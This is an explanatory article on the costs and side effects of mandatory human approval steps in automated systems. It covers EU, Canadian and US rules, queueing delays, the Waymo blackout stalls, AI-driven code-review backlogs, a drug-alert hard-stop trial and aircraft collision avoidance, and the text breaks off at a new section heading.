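# Side effects of mandatory human oversight steps in automated systems

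## What a mandatory human step is and why laws require it

A mandatory human step is a point in an automated process where a person must act before the process may continue. Many coding agents, which are AI programs that write software and run it on the user's computer, include such a step. For example, if an agent is fixing a bug and is about to delete a folder of old files, the program shows the exact command and halts until the user clicks to allow or refuse it. The person who carries out the human step, here the user, is the reviewer.

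Laws, company policies and product designs put similar steps into lending, welfare, policing and medicine. These steps are meant to catch errors and keep a person accountable. They also have side effects: delay, approvals by people who haven't read what they are approving, worse decisions, blame that falls on the wrong person, and dependence on whoever has the power to approve.

### Four forms

The coding example is an approval gate, in which the system proposes an action and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. Under a human-first rule, the person must record a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. For example, a hospital might have a radiologist write down a reading of a scan before the software's marks appear.

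Some American bills come close to a human-first rule. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026), an overview of US legislation, describes a California bill that would require an employer's reviewer to compile independent evidence about a worker before relying on an algorithm's advice to fire or promote. A Washington bill would stop schools from disciplining students based on a predictive score without an independent human investigation. As Khan describes them, both bills require separate evidence but don't require the human to judge first, so the reviewer could still see the score before looking for evidence.

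Other systems act alone most of the time and request confirmation only in unusual cases. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives the example of a welfare system that passes a file to an official when income records contradict what the applicant declared. This form uses the least human time but depends most on the machine, because the system has to detect that a case is unusual. The EDPS warns that people wrongly assume it will. A system can register high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody built a way for it to hand the case to a person.

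The last form is the second signature, where two people must agree before anything happens. Banks use it for large payments, and EU law will require it for some biometric matches.

In all four forms the system waits for a person, which it does not do under general monitoring. An operator who watches a control screen with a hand near the stop button is overseeing the system, but the process continues unless the operator stops it. An absent operator therefore lets errors through, while an absent reviewer at an approval gate holds up good and bad actions alike. An appeal is not a human step in this sense either, since the decision has usually taken effect by the time anyone looks at it again.

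Statutes rarely distinguish between these things. Khan found bills that require "oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" or "intervention", and close reading is often needed to tell whether a person must act before the system can proceed.

### Why lawmakers want a person there

The most obvious reason is that automated systems misclassify people and run into situations their designers never foresaw, and a person may notice. The EDPS regards review during operation as the most consequential kind of oversight because someone can still intervene before the output takes effect. A later appeal can restore a benefit that an agency wrongly refused, but it cannot undo an arrest.

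Lawmakers also want someone to be answerable. Nobody can fire a program or question it under oath, so requiring an official to sign the decision gives an injured person someone to pursue. The EDPS is wary of this argument and cautions that organisations should not add a person to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

Another reason is respect for the person affected, which is harder to measure. On this view, someone who loses a job or a benefit should have their case considered by another human who can listen and change the decision, even if a machine would have reached the same answer. Procedural fairness is a related idea in administrative law. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes it as a principle that requires more as the significance of a decision and its impact on a person's rights increase.

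These reasons can call for different steps. An official who listens to every applicant but confirms every machine decision catches no errors, though applicants may still get the hearing they were owed. A contractor reviewing thousands of anonymous files may be good at spotting mistakes but leave applicants with nobody to talk to. Evidence that reviewers miss most errors is a serious objection to requiring a human step to catch errors, and a weaker one to requiring it so that applicants are heard. The politics of jobs also matters in the United States. Khan reports that unions and labour advocates see these provisions as a vital protection against job loss, an aim with no direct bearing on accuracy.

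### What the European rules demand

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions that a law authorises, and explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

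Because of the word "solely", the Article does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, which gives an organisation a reason to place an employee between the algorithm and the outcome. The EDPS, which says it is not offering a legal interpretation, argues that a decision is in effect automated if the employee accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 began using an algorithm to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score. The scholar Ben Green has gone further and argued that oversight policies can lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms.

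EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal to revise Article 22 would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, seems to have had doubts as well, since EDRi's March *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the change appeared to be missing from the Council's draft compromise.

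Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a separate law, sets its own rule on oversight for "high-risk" systems. The examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates applicants for credit, as well as safety components in transport. For nearly all high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision.

The first paragraph, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces it, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. A further paragraph lists what the people in charge must be in a position to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

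- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it halts safely

Every item on the list is an ability, and none requires the system to wait for a person. Under this wording, a bank could plausibly let a credit model decide by itself while trained staff monitor it and can stop it, if this suits the risk. That might conflict with Article 22 of the GDPR, because the credit decision would be solely automated. The GDPR, the older law, pushes harder towards involving a person in each decision.

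Article 14 does require a human step for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, bases the rule on the significant consequences of an incorrect match, and adds that the requirement should not become an unnecessary burden. A large exception lets police, border, migration and asylum authorities act without the second person's confirmation where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though their mistaken matches can lead to detention.

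None of this binds high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 14, after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the earlier date for the stand-alone uses as 2 August 2026. A system on the market before its date falls under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Because Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems, evidence about its likely effects has to come from other human steps.

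### Canada and the American states

Canada's directive applies to federal departments rather than companies. Under the version in force in 2024, a department first rates a system's impact on a four-level scale. At Levels I and II, where effects are usually reversible and short-lived, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, where effects can be hard or impossible to reverse, the process must include specific points where a human intervenes, and a human must make the final decision. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger senior accountability and better testing among the main changes.

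The directive also avoids the problem with "solely". According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers partial automation even where an officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid the testing and notice rules by having an officer sign off.

Most of the new American provisions apply to one sector at a time. Khan sorts them into four groups. The first requires only some human review, as in a 2025 Virginia law that requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. The second gives workers the power to reject or override the machine, and the third gives more weight to the worker's own evaluation. The fourth reserves tasks for people, as an Illinois nursing bill would do with patient assessments and triage. Insurance has its own rules on who must review a denial of care. Khan notes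 that under some bills in the first group, a company need not disclose its use of AI if a human has reviewed the document, and that even a cursory review can be enough.

Two broader state regimes start on 1 January 2027. One is California's, which covers technology that makes a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists what counts as involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A company that meets this test is outside the rules. With some exceptions, other companies must offer people either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

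Colorado requires human review only after a decision has been made. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a person who has suffered an adverse outcome may request "meaningful human review", which the company must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The system need not wait for a reviewer, and most decisions will never reach one. The law's start date is still in dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law. In October, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties because the rules would appear so late (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

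Colorado's definition of a meaningful review is unusually exact. The reviewer needs training, access to the primary evidence, enough information to understand the output, and authority to override it. These requirements overlap with the conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS takes from the researcher Sarah Sterz and colleagues: a means to intervene, relevant information, real agency, and intentions that fit the role. Colorado adds that the reviewer must not "default to the system output". An inspector can easily check a training record, but it is much harder to establish whether a reviewer defaulted. If a reviewer agrees with the system 98 times in 100, the reviewer may not be checking the output, or the system may be right that often.

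### Counting what a reviewer does

Three terms help separate those possibilities. The base rate is the share of proposed actions that are bad. The catch rate is the share of those bad actions that the reviewer stops. A wrongful block is a good action that the reviewer refuses or delays.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent proposes 1,000 actions. The base rate is 2 per cent, so 20 actions are bad and 980 are good. The reviewer has a catch rate of 75 per cent and mistakenly refuses 5 per cent of the good actions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the reviewer answers at once, so the only wrongful blocks are mistaken refusals.

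| | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions that go ahead | 20 | 5 |
| Good actions refused | 0 | 49 |
| Actions that a person must read | 0 | 1,000 |

The reviewer refuses 64 actions, and 49 of those refusals are mistakes. This can still be worthwhile if a bad action wipes a customer's database and a wrongful refusal delays someone by two minutes. But the trade-off gets worse as the agent improves. If only 0.2 per cent of proposed actions are bad, 10,000 proposals include 20 bad ones. The same reviewer still stops 15 of them, but now wrongly refuses 499 good actions.

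Approval records also reveal little about how well a reviewer checks. If 2 per cent of actions are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98 per cent of all actions, and one who never reads anything approves 100 per cent. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to know which actions were bad.

The step's side effects are the differences between the two columns, which compare the system with and without the step. The 49 refusals are side effects, but the five bad actions that the reviewer misses are not, because they would have gone ahead anyway. Comparing the reviewer with one who never errs would make any human step look harmful, while counting only the 15 catches would hide its side effects.

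Many experiments instead compare people's decisions with and without a machine's recommendation. The EDPS describes a 2021 study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases, some of which included a machine's recommendation. The clinicians chose less accurately when the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily read explanation. This is good evidence of how a machine affects clinicians' judgement, but it doesn't show what clinicians add to the machine. Measuring that would require a third arm in which the recommendation took effect without review.

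In ECGI's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis objects that regulators who insist on a human decision-maker then mostly test the software as though it decided by itself. With Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin, Gillis built a formal model of a person who decides with an algorithm's help. In the model, if the person is biased, withholding a protected characteristic such as race from the algorithm can fail to narrow the gap between groups in the final decisions, and can even widen it.

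## Queues for human approval

The arithmetic for the coding agent was based on a reviewer who answers at once. Reviewers often have other requests to handle first, so each new request has to wait. If requests arrive faster than reviewers can read them, the wait keeps growing. But waits become long well before that point, while the reviewer still has idle minutes in every hour.

### How waiting time depends on workload

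Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple model for a single reviewer. Let λ be the average number of requests that arrive per hour and μ the average number the reviewer can handle per hour. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from a request's arrival to the decision is

W = 1 / (μ − λ) hours.

A new request finds, on average, L others ahead of it, including the one the reviewer is reading. Each takes an average of 1/μ hours, and so does the new one, so W = (L + 1)/μ. By Little's law, L = λW. Substituting this into the first equation and solving for W gives the formula, W = 1/(μ − λ).

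For a reviewer who can handle 60 requests an hour, or one a minute, it gives these times:

| Requests arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour |
| 90 | More than all of it | No stable average: the backlog grows by 30 an hour |

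Each time in the last column includes one minute of reading, and the rest is waiting. When arrivals rise from 48 to 57 an hour, the workload grows by less than a fifth, but the time to a decision quadruples because the reviewer's spare capacity drops from 12 requests an hour to 3. Requests arrive in irregular clusters, and the reviewer needs spare capacity to work through each cluster before the next. Idle time earlier in the day doesn't help, because nobody can read a request before it arrives. A company that wants quick approvals therefore has to pay reviewers to be idle some of the time.

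The formula assumes that one reviewer takes requests one at a time and never leaves the desk, that requests arrive randomly and independently at a constant average rate, and that nobody withdraws a request. It also assumes that reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which most requests are quick and a few take very long. Under this distribution, the time already spent on a request doesn't help predict the time remaining, which is why the derivation counts the half-read request in full. The result is a long-run average, and individual waits vary widely around it.

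Delays are shorter under other assumptions. If every request took exactly one minute to read, the average time per request at 57 arrivals an hour, including any wait, would be 10.5 minutes instead of 20. Two reviewers sharing a single queue of 114 requests an hour are each as busy as one reviewer with 57, but the average would be only about 10 minutes because a request waits only when both are occupied. Large teams can therefore be kept busier than a lone reviewer without longer delays.

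The reviewer's pace in the model also stays constant however long the queue gets. In practice, people may keep up by reading less of each request, which shortens the queue but brings approval fatigue.

If a reviewer can handle 60 requests an hour and 90 arrive, 60 requests will be waiting after two hours, and a new one will take about an hour to reach the front. The delay continues after the surge ends. If arrivals fall to 48 an hour, the reviewer can clear only 12 of the waiting requests each hour and needs five hours to catch up, or twenty hours if arrivals fall only to 57.

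### When all the machines stop for the same reason

For automated systems, the least safe of these assumptions is that requests arrive independently. Human drivers each decide for themselves how to handle a confusing junction, but cars that run the same software, with the same threshold for requesting help, are likely to stop for the same reason at the same time.

In an invented example, 1,000 machines run around the clock and each requests confirmation once every 20 hours, for a total of 50 requests an hour. The reviewer from the table answers each request an average of 6 minutes after it arrives. Once a year, something happens that none of the machines can classify, and all of them send a request within a few minutes, leaving the reviewer with almost 17 hours of reading.

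Those 1,000 requests add only about 0.2 per cent to the year's total of 438,000. Spread evenly over the year, they would lengthen the average decision by about four seconds, so a manager who set staffing from average demand would see no reason to hire anyone. Sharing a queue among several reviewers works for chance clusters, because one reviewer is often free while another is busy, but it doesn't solve this problem because all the reviewers are busy at once.

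### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis running there.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and cross without help, but a car sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm its choice. This human step is reserved for unusual cases, and the blackout created such a case at every junction in the affected area. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers, which added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.

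The problem took some hours to develop. At a city hearing in March 2026, covered by the local news site The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain said the cars had managed the early part of the blackout without many problems. As the outage continued into the evening and the cars met more dark junctions, they sent more requests and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. Questioning at the hearing also revealed that the company has about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

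Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the outage area and stopped for more than two minutes a total of 1,593 times, according to company figures in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator. Some accounts, including a summary of the hearing by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), mistake the number of stops for the number of cars and report that over 1,500 cars stalled. In 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on. Staff or first responders had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA.

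Delaying a safe crossing for a human step is a wrongful block. The 96 per cent figure suggests that many of the stoppages were wrongful blocks, but it doesn't prove this, because a remote assistant may have changed what the car did next. The published totals also don't show how many of the stopped cars were waiting for a confirmation.

City records show some of the consequences. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo car. City staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another stopped car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a city transit vehicle waited 41 minutes behind a third. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

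The hotline became a second queue. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The same event filled both queues, because the city was asking for help with stopped cars when Waymo had the most of them.

Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. This is consistent with a backlog of confirmation requests that outlasted the surge, but the cars also still had to drive through the same dark junctions to get off the streets. The confirmation step did not cause all of the disruption. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car at the substation soon after 2:20 pm, hours before the evening build-up that Jain described. SFMTA acknowledged that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and added that its records undercount the interference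 because staff put their emergency work first.

Outside experts mostly treated the stoppages as a failure to plan for demand. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have caused longer delays than a staff shortage alone would explain. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival might then clear a car to move while the car blocking it still waits for an answer.

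Waymo said it set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had few cars on the road, and that the checks had worked in smaller outages. It responded to the blackout mainly by reducing the number of requests. An update to the whole fleet gave the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". SFCTA reported that by the March hearing Waymo had also trained more hotline staff and introduced a triage system for urgent problems.

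Cutting requests is a more reliable remedy for a surge than hiring, because a company can hardly keep enough staff on call for a demand that comes once in several years. But it also removes some of the protection that the checks gave. Outsiders can't judge whether the benefit outweighs that loss without knowing how often remote assistants had stopped cars from making bad crossings, and Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't include that number. A company can also prevent requests by taking its cars off the road in advance. Waymo announced such a pause in the Bay Area before storms in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), though remote assistance may not have played a part in the decision.

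San Francisco struggled to get basic numbers from Waymo. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a regulatory conference in January at which Waymo's representative refused to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. The company later disclosed the number of cars and stoppages but kept the length and location of each stoppage confidential, so the city couldn't check which ones had been near fire stations or on bus routes. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, what its ratio of remote operators to cars was, or when it would have more capacity to respond. Without that ratio, nobody outside the company can calculate how close to capacity the operators normally work.

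Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman argue that robotaxi companies should face additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. The queue model supports this, because a larger fleet sends more requests in a shared emergency, even if each car has become less likely to need help on an ordinary day.

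### Code review

Software companies have a slower and more ordinary version of the same problem. Developers submit proposed code changes as pull requests, and a colleague usually reviews each one before it takes effect. AI now writes much of this code, so pull requests arrive faster, but reviewers have no more time to read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI. By the end of the study period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

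In the simple queue model, if a reviewer is busy more than half the time, doubling the load without speeding up reviews makes the backlog grow without end. That didn't happen because the company sent a smaller share of pull requests through human review, down from 89 to 68 per cent. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Reviews with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent of pull requests. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of pull requests, so the typical reviewer was giving about twice as many of them.

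The company could do this because human review was its custom and had exceptions even before the mandate. If a law had required a person to approve every change, the pull requests would have had to wait, or reviewers would have had to approve them faster.

He and colleagues measured how long merged pull requests took from the first saved change to completion. The time within which nine in ten were finished rose to about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell. For those that received a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall speed recovered because more of the work bypassed careful human review, which was still slower than before.

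These figures come from one company and have no control group. If the simple pull requests had gone to the AI tool, the ones that still received comments in 2026 may also have been harder than average, and so have taken longer even without a queue.

The researchers also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written ones waited about 15 per cent longer for a first human review and then took about 20 per cent longer to finish. This comparison is limited as evidence about queues, because both kinds of pull request compete for the same reviewers in the same month, so a general backlog would slow both. The gap may instead reflect something about AI-written code that takes people longer to settle.

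It is unclear what the company lost by reviewing less. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems.

Evidence from the wider industry that review is the bottleneck is more indirect. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. With the full range of AI tools, developers made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) but released only 30 per cent more software. The economists attribute the difference to human bottlenecks at later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps.

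They fit this pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the work of checking and assembling it. With their fitted values, a tool that produced unlimited code but helped with nothing else would raise the next stage's output by only about 59 per cent.

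But the model covers all human effort, and approval by a colleague is only one part of that. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741 per cent, files changed by 187 per cent, commits by 109 per cent, pull requests opened by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. Much of the gain had disappeared before the developer opened a pull request, and so before a colleague's review could have delayed the work. Review may explain some of the later drop from 65 to 20 per cent, but testing and decisions about what to release could explain it too. Review is therefore only a plausible constraint on GitHub as a whole, although it was a measured one at the company that He and colleagues studied.

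Developers describe code review as a growing burden. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and 2,590 survey responses. Developers reported that pull requests had become larger and more numerous, and that the people submitting them took less care. Those who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up. The tools may still help, since developers with the longest queues may be the most likely to try them.

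A heavier load does not always lead people to skip review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very active accounts rather than a general change in habits.

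The developers Newman and colleagues surveyed rated two approaches as most helpful: more support for review from their organisation, and moving some of the checking back to the author. The researchers recommend, for example, that authors run an AI review and fix what it finds before submitting anything to a colleague. Each request then takes less time to read, which raises μ in the queue model. When a reviewer is close to full capacity, even a small increase in μ shortens the wait considerably. If the reviewer with 57 arrivals an hour could handle 63 requests instead of 60, the average time to a decision would fall from 20 minutes to 10.

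## When waiting for a person is itself dangerous

Waiting for a person is dangerous when the situation can get worse during the wait. A patient may need an antibiotic tonight, and two aircraft at the same height may be less than a minute from collision. In other cases, a human step does little more than add delay. A bank can usually hold a transfer until tomorrow without harming anyone, and a slow code review leaves the old version of a program running, so its users may never notice the delay.

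The harm a human step can cause therefore depends on how long a person takes to respond, compared with how long the situation can safely stay as it is. Stopping can itself create danger, as it did when some of the Waymo cars that stopped during the San Francisco blackout got in the way of emergency crews. Similarly, a coding agent might take a shop's website offline to move the customer database, then halt for permission to run the last command. If the reviewer is at lunch, the shop stays closed until they return, even if every action the agent proposed was correct.

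### A hard stop on two drugs

A randomised trial in medicine shows how waiting for a person can be dangerous. A hard stop is a warning that blocks an action until someone other than the user agrees to it. Strom, Schinnar, Aberra and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tested something close to one at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The alert warned against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Many warnings in prescribing software concern interactions that rarely matter, but Brian Strom, quoted by the university's health system, Penn Medicine, called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", so this alert was more likely than most to help patients.

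The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups, starting in August 2006. In one group, clinicians who tried to prescribe the two drugs together could not finish the order without phoning the pharmacy. The stop was "nearly" hard because clinicians could still get both drugs by certifying that the patient needed them. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician to warn of the risk, as was usual practice.

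The two groups wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and 342 of these set off an alert. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 per cent) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5 per cent) in the control group. After adjustment, the odds of reordering in the hard-stop group were about an eighth of those in the control group (odds ratio 0.12, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33).

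The ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had gone without a drug they needed, two the antibiotic and two warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though none of the patients came to harm. The same board had at first rejected the study because it thought the hard stop was so obviously better that leaving other patients with the pharmacist's phone call would be unethical.

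Strom thought the clinicians had probably got distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacy. This casts some doubt on the headline result, because not reordering within ten minutes counted as a desired response whether the clinician had given up the combination or had meant to phone and forgotten. Some of the apparent successes may therefore have been the same lapses that ended the trial.

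About 26 of the 194 hard-stop alerts would have led to the desired response at the control group's rate. The hard stop added about 85 more such responses, with four known delays in treatment. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how much harm the added responses prevented and how much the delays caused, but the trial's main measure was prescribing rather than bleeding. In an editorial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston argued that the patients who waited for the antibiotic faced a greater risk from the delay than from the drug combination, because the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections.

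The hospitals abandoned the hard stop and kept the pharmacist's call. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Strom recommended keeping hard stops for situations with no alternative, such as a pregnant woman's prescription for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. A delay does little harm in that case because the patient shouldn't get the drug anyway.

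Requiring a phone call has worked better where delay did little harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They called after only 3 per cent of the alerts, and the rule avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time. Doctors sometimes repeat a test on purpose to follow a change, but blocking an accidental duplicate rarely harms the patient.

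Instead of using the block, the software at Horng and colleagues' own hospital drew a red highlight around the box for anything already ordered during the same emergency visit. Duplicate laboratory orders fell by 49 per cent and duplicate scans by 40 per cent, with no clear change for medicines. This was a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised trial, but the highlight has the advantage of not making anyone wait for another person.

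Prescribing alerts in general have a good record. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies and found that 58 reported better prescribing, including 8 of the 13 randomised trials. Most of these studies tested alerts that clinicians must respond to before continuing, though not necessarily by getting someone else's agreement. Eleven studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of these found a benefit, such as fewer falls or shorter stays in intensive care. One found more infections after heart surgery when an alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics, although the researchers considered the rate acceptable.

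The review counts the Philadelphia trial among its 58 successes because prescribing did change, so the total is a poor guide to whether blocking an order is safe. Most of the studies also fell short on quality. Only two of the randomised trials clearly concealed which group the next participant would join, and studies that found no benefit may have gone unpublished. The review supports warning clinicians about bad prescriptions much more strongly than it supports making patients wait until a clinician has dealt with the warning.

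### How an aircraft avoids a collision

A clinician who forgets a phone call may have hours in which to remember it, but pilots on a collision course have seconds. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control:

1. About once a second, the equipment sends a radio query to nearby aircraft. A transponder on each one replies automatically with its height, and the time the reply takes gives its distance.
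2. From a series of replies, a computer estimates when the two aircraft will be closest and how much height will separate them.
3. If they may come too close, the crew gets a traffic advisory, which prompts them to look for the other aircraft and get ready.
4. If the danger continues, a resolution advisory (RA) follows, usually between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest point. This is an instruction to change or limit vertical speed, such as "climb" or "level off". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew doesn't climb into the other's path.
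5. The pilot flies the manoeuvre. The computer reassesses it every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction until the conflict is over.

On most aircraft, the flight path doesn't change until the pilot moves the controls, so there is a human step between the calculation and the manoeuvre. The standard model of a pilot's response assumes a five-second reaction time, followed by an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. At that acceleration, an aircraft in level flight takes another 3.1 seconds to reach the usual climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second).

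Suppose the instruction to climb comes 25 seconds before the two aircraft are closest. A pilot who reacts in five seconds will have climbed about 460 feet by then, but one who takes 15 seconds, perhaps to look for the other aircraft or ask the controller, will have climbed only about 210. Each second of delay beyond the first five reduces the height gained by 25 feet.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

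When a person has to carry out a manoeuvre that a system has calculated, one danger is delay and another is that the person may also have instructions from somebody else. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying dozens of schoolchildren and a DHL cargo Boeing were at the same height on crossing courses over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone and covering two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend.

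Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Boeing crew followed theirs, but the Tupolev crew continued to follow the controller, who could not see either TCAS instruction on his screen. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller's instruction for the Tupolev to descend was sensible as long as the Boeing stayed level, but it became fatal once the Boeing crew also had an instruction to descend. TCAS had coordinated the two aircraft, and the controller's instruction, which was not part of that coordination, undid it.

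*ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002), dated the same month as the Überlingen collision, describes a similar case. Two aircraft were flying towards each other at about 7,000 feet while the controller was busy with another conflict. The controller told the crew of one, a Boeing 737, to descend. A few seconds later, TCAS issued coordinated instructions to both crews, and the other crew's instruction was also to descend. The Boeing's instruction should therefore have been to climb, the opposite of what the controller had just told its crew.

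The German investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the two crews had no shared rule for whether to follow TCAS or the controller. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even when a controller instructs otherwise. Once a crew reports that it is responding to one, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over. According to the airline operations group OPSGROUP, the only exception is a more serious danger to the aircraft, such as terrain or a stall.

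### How often pilots comply

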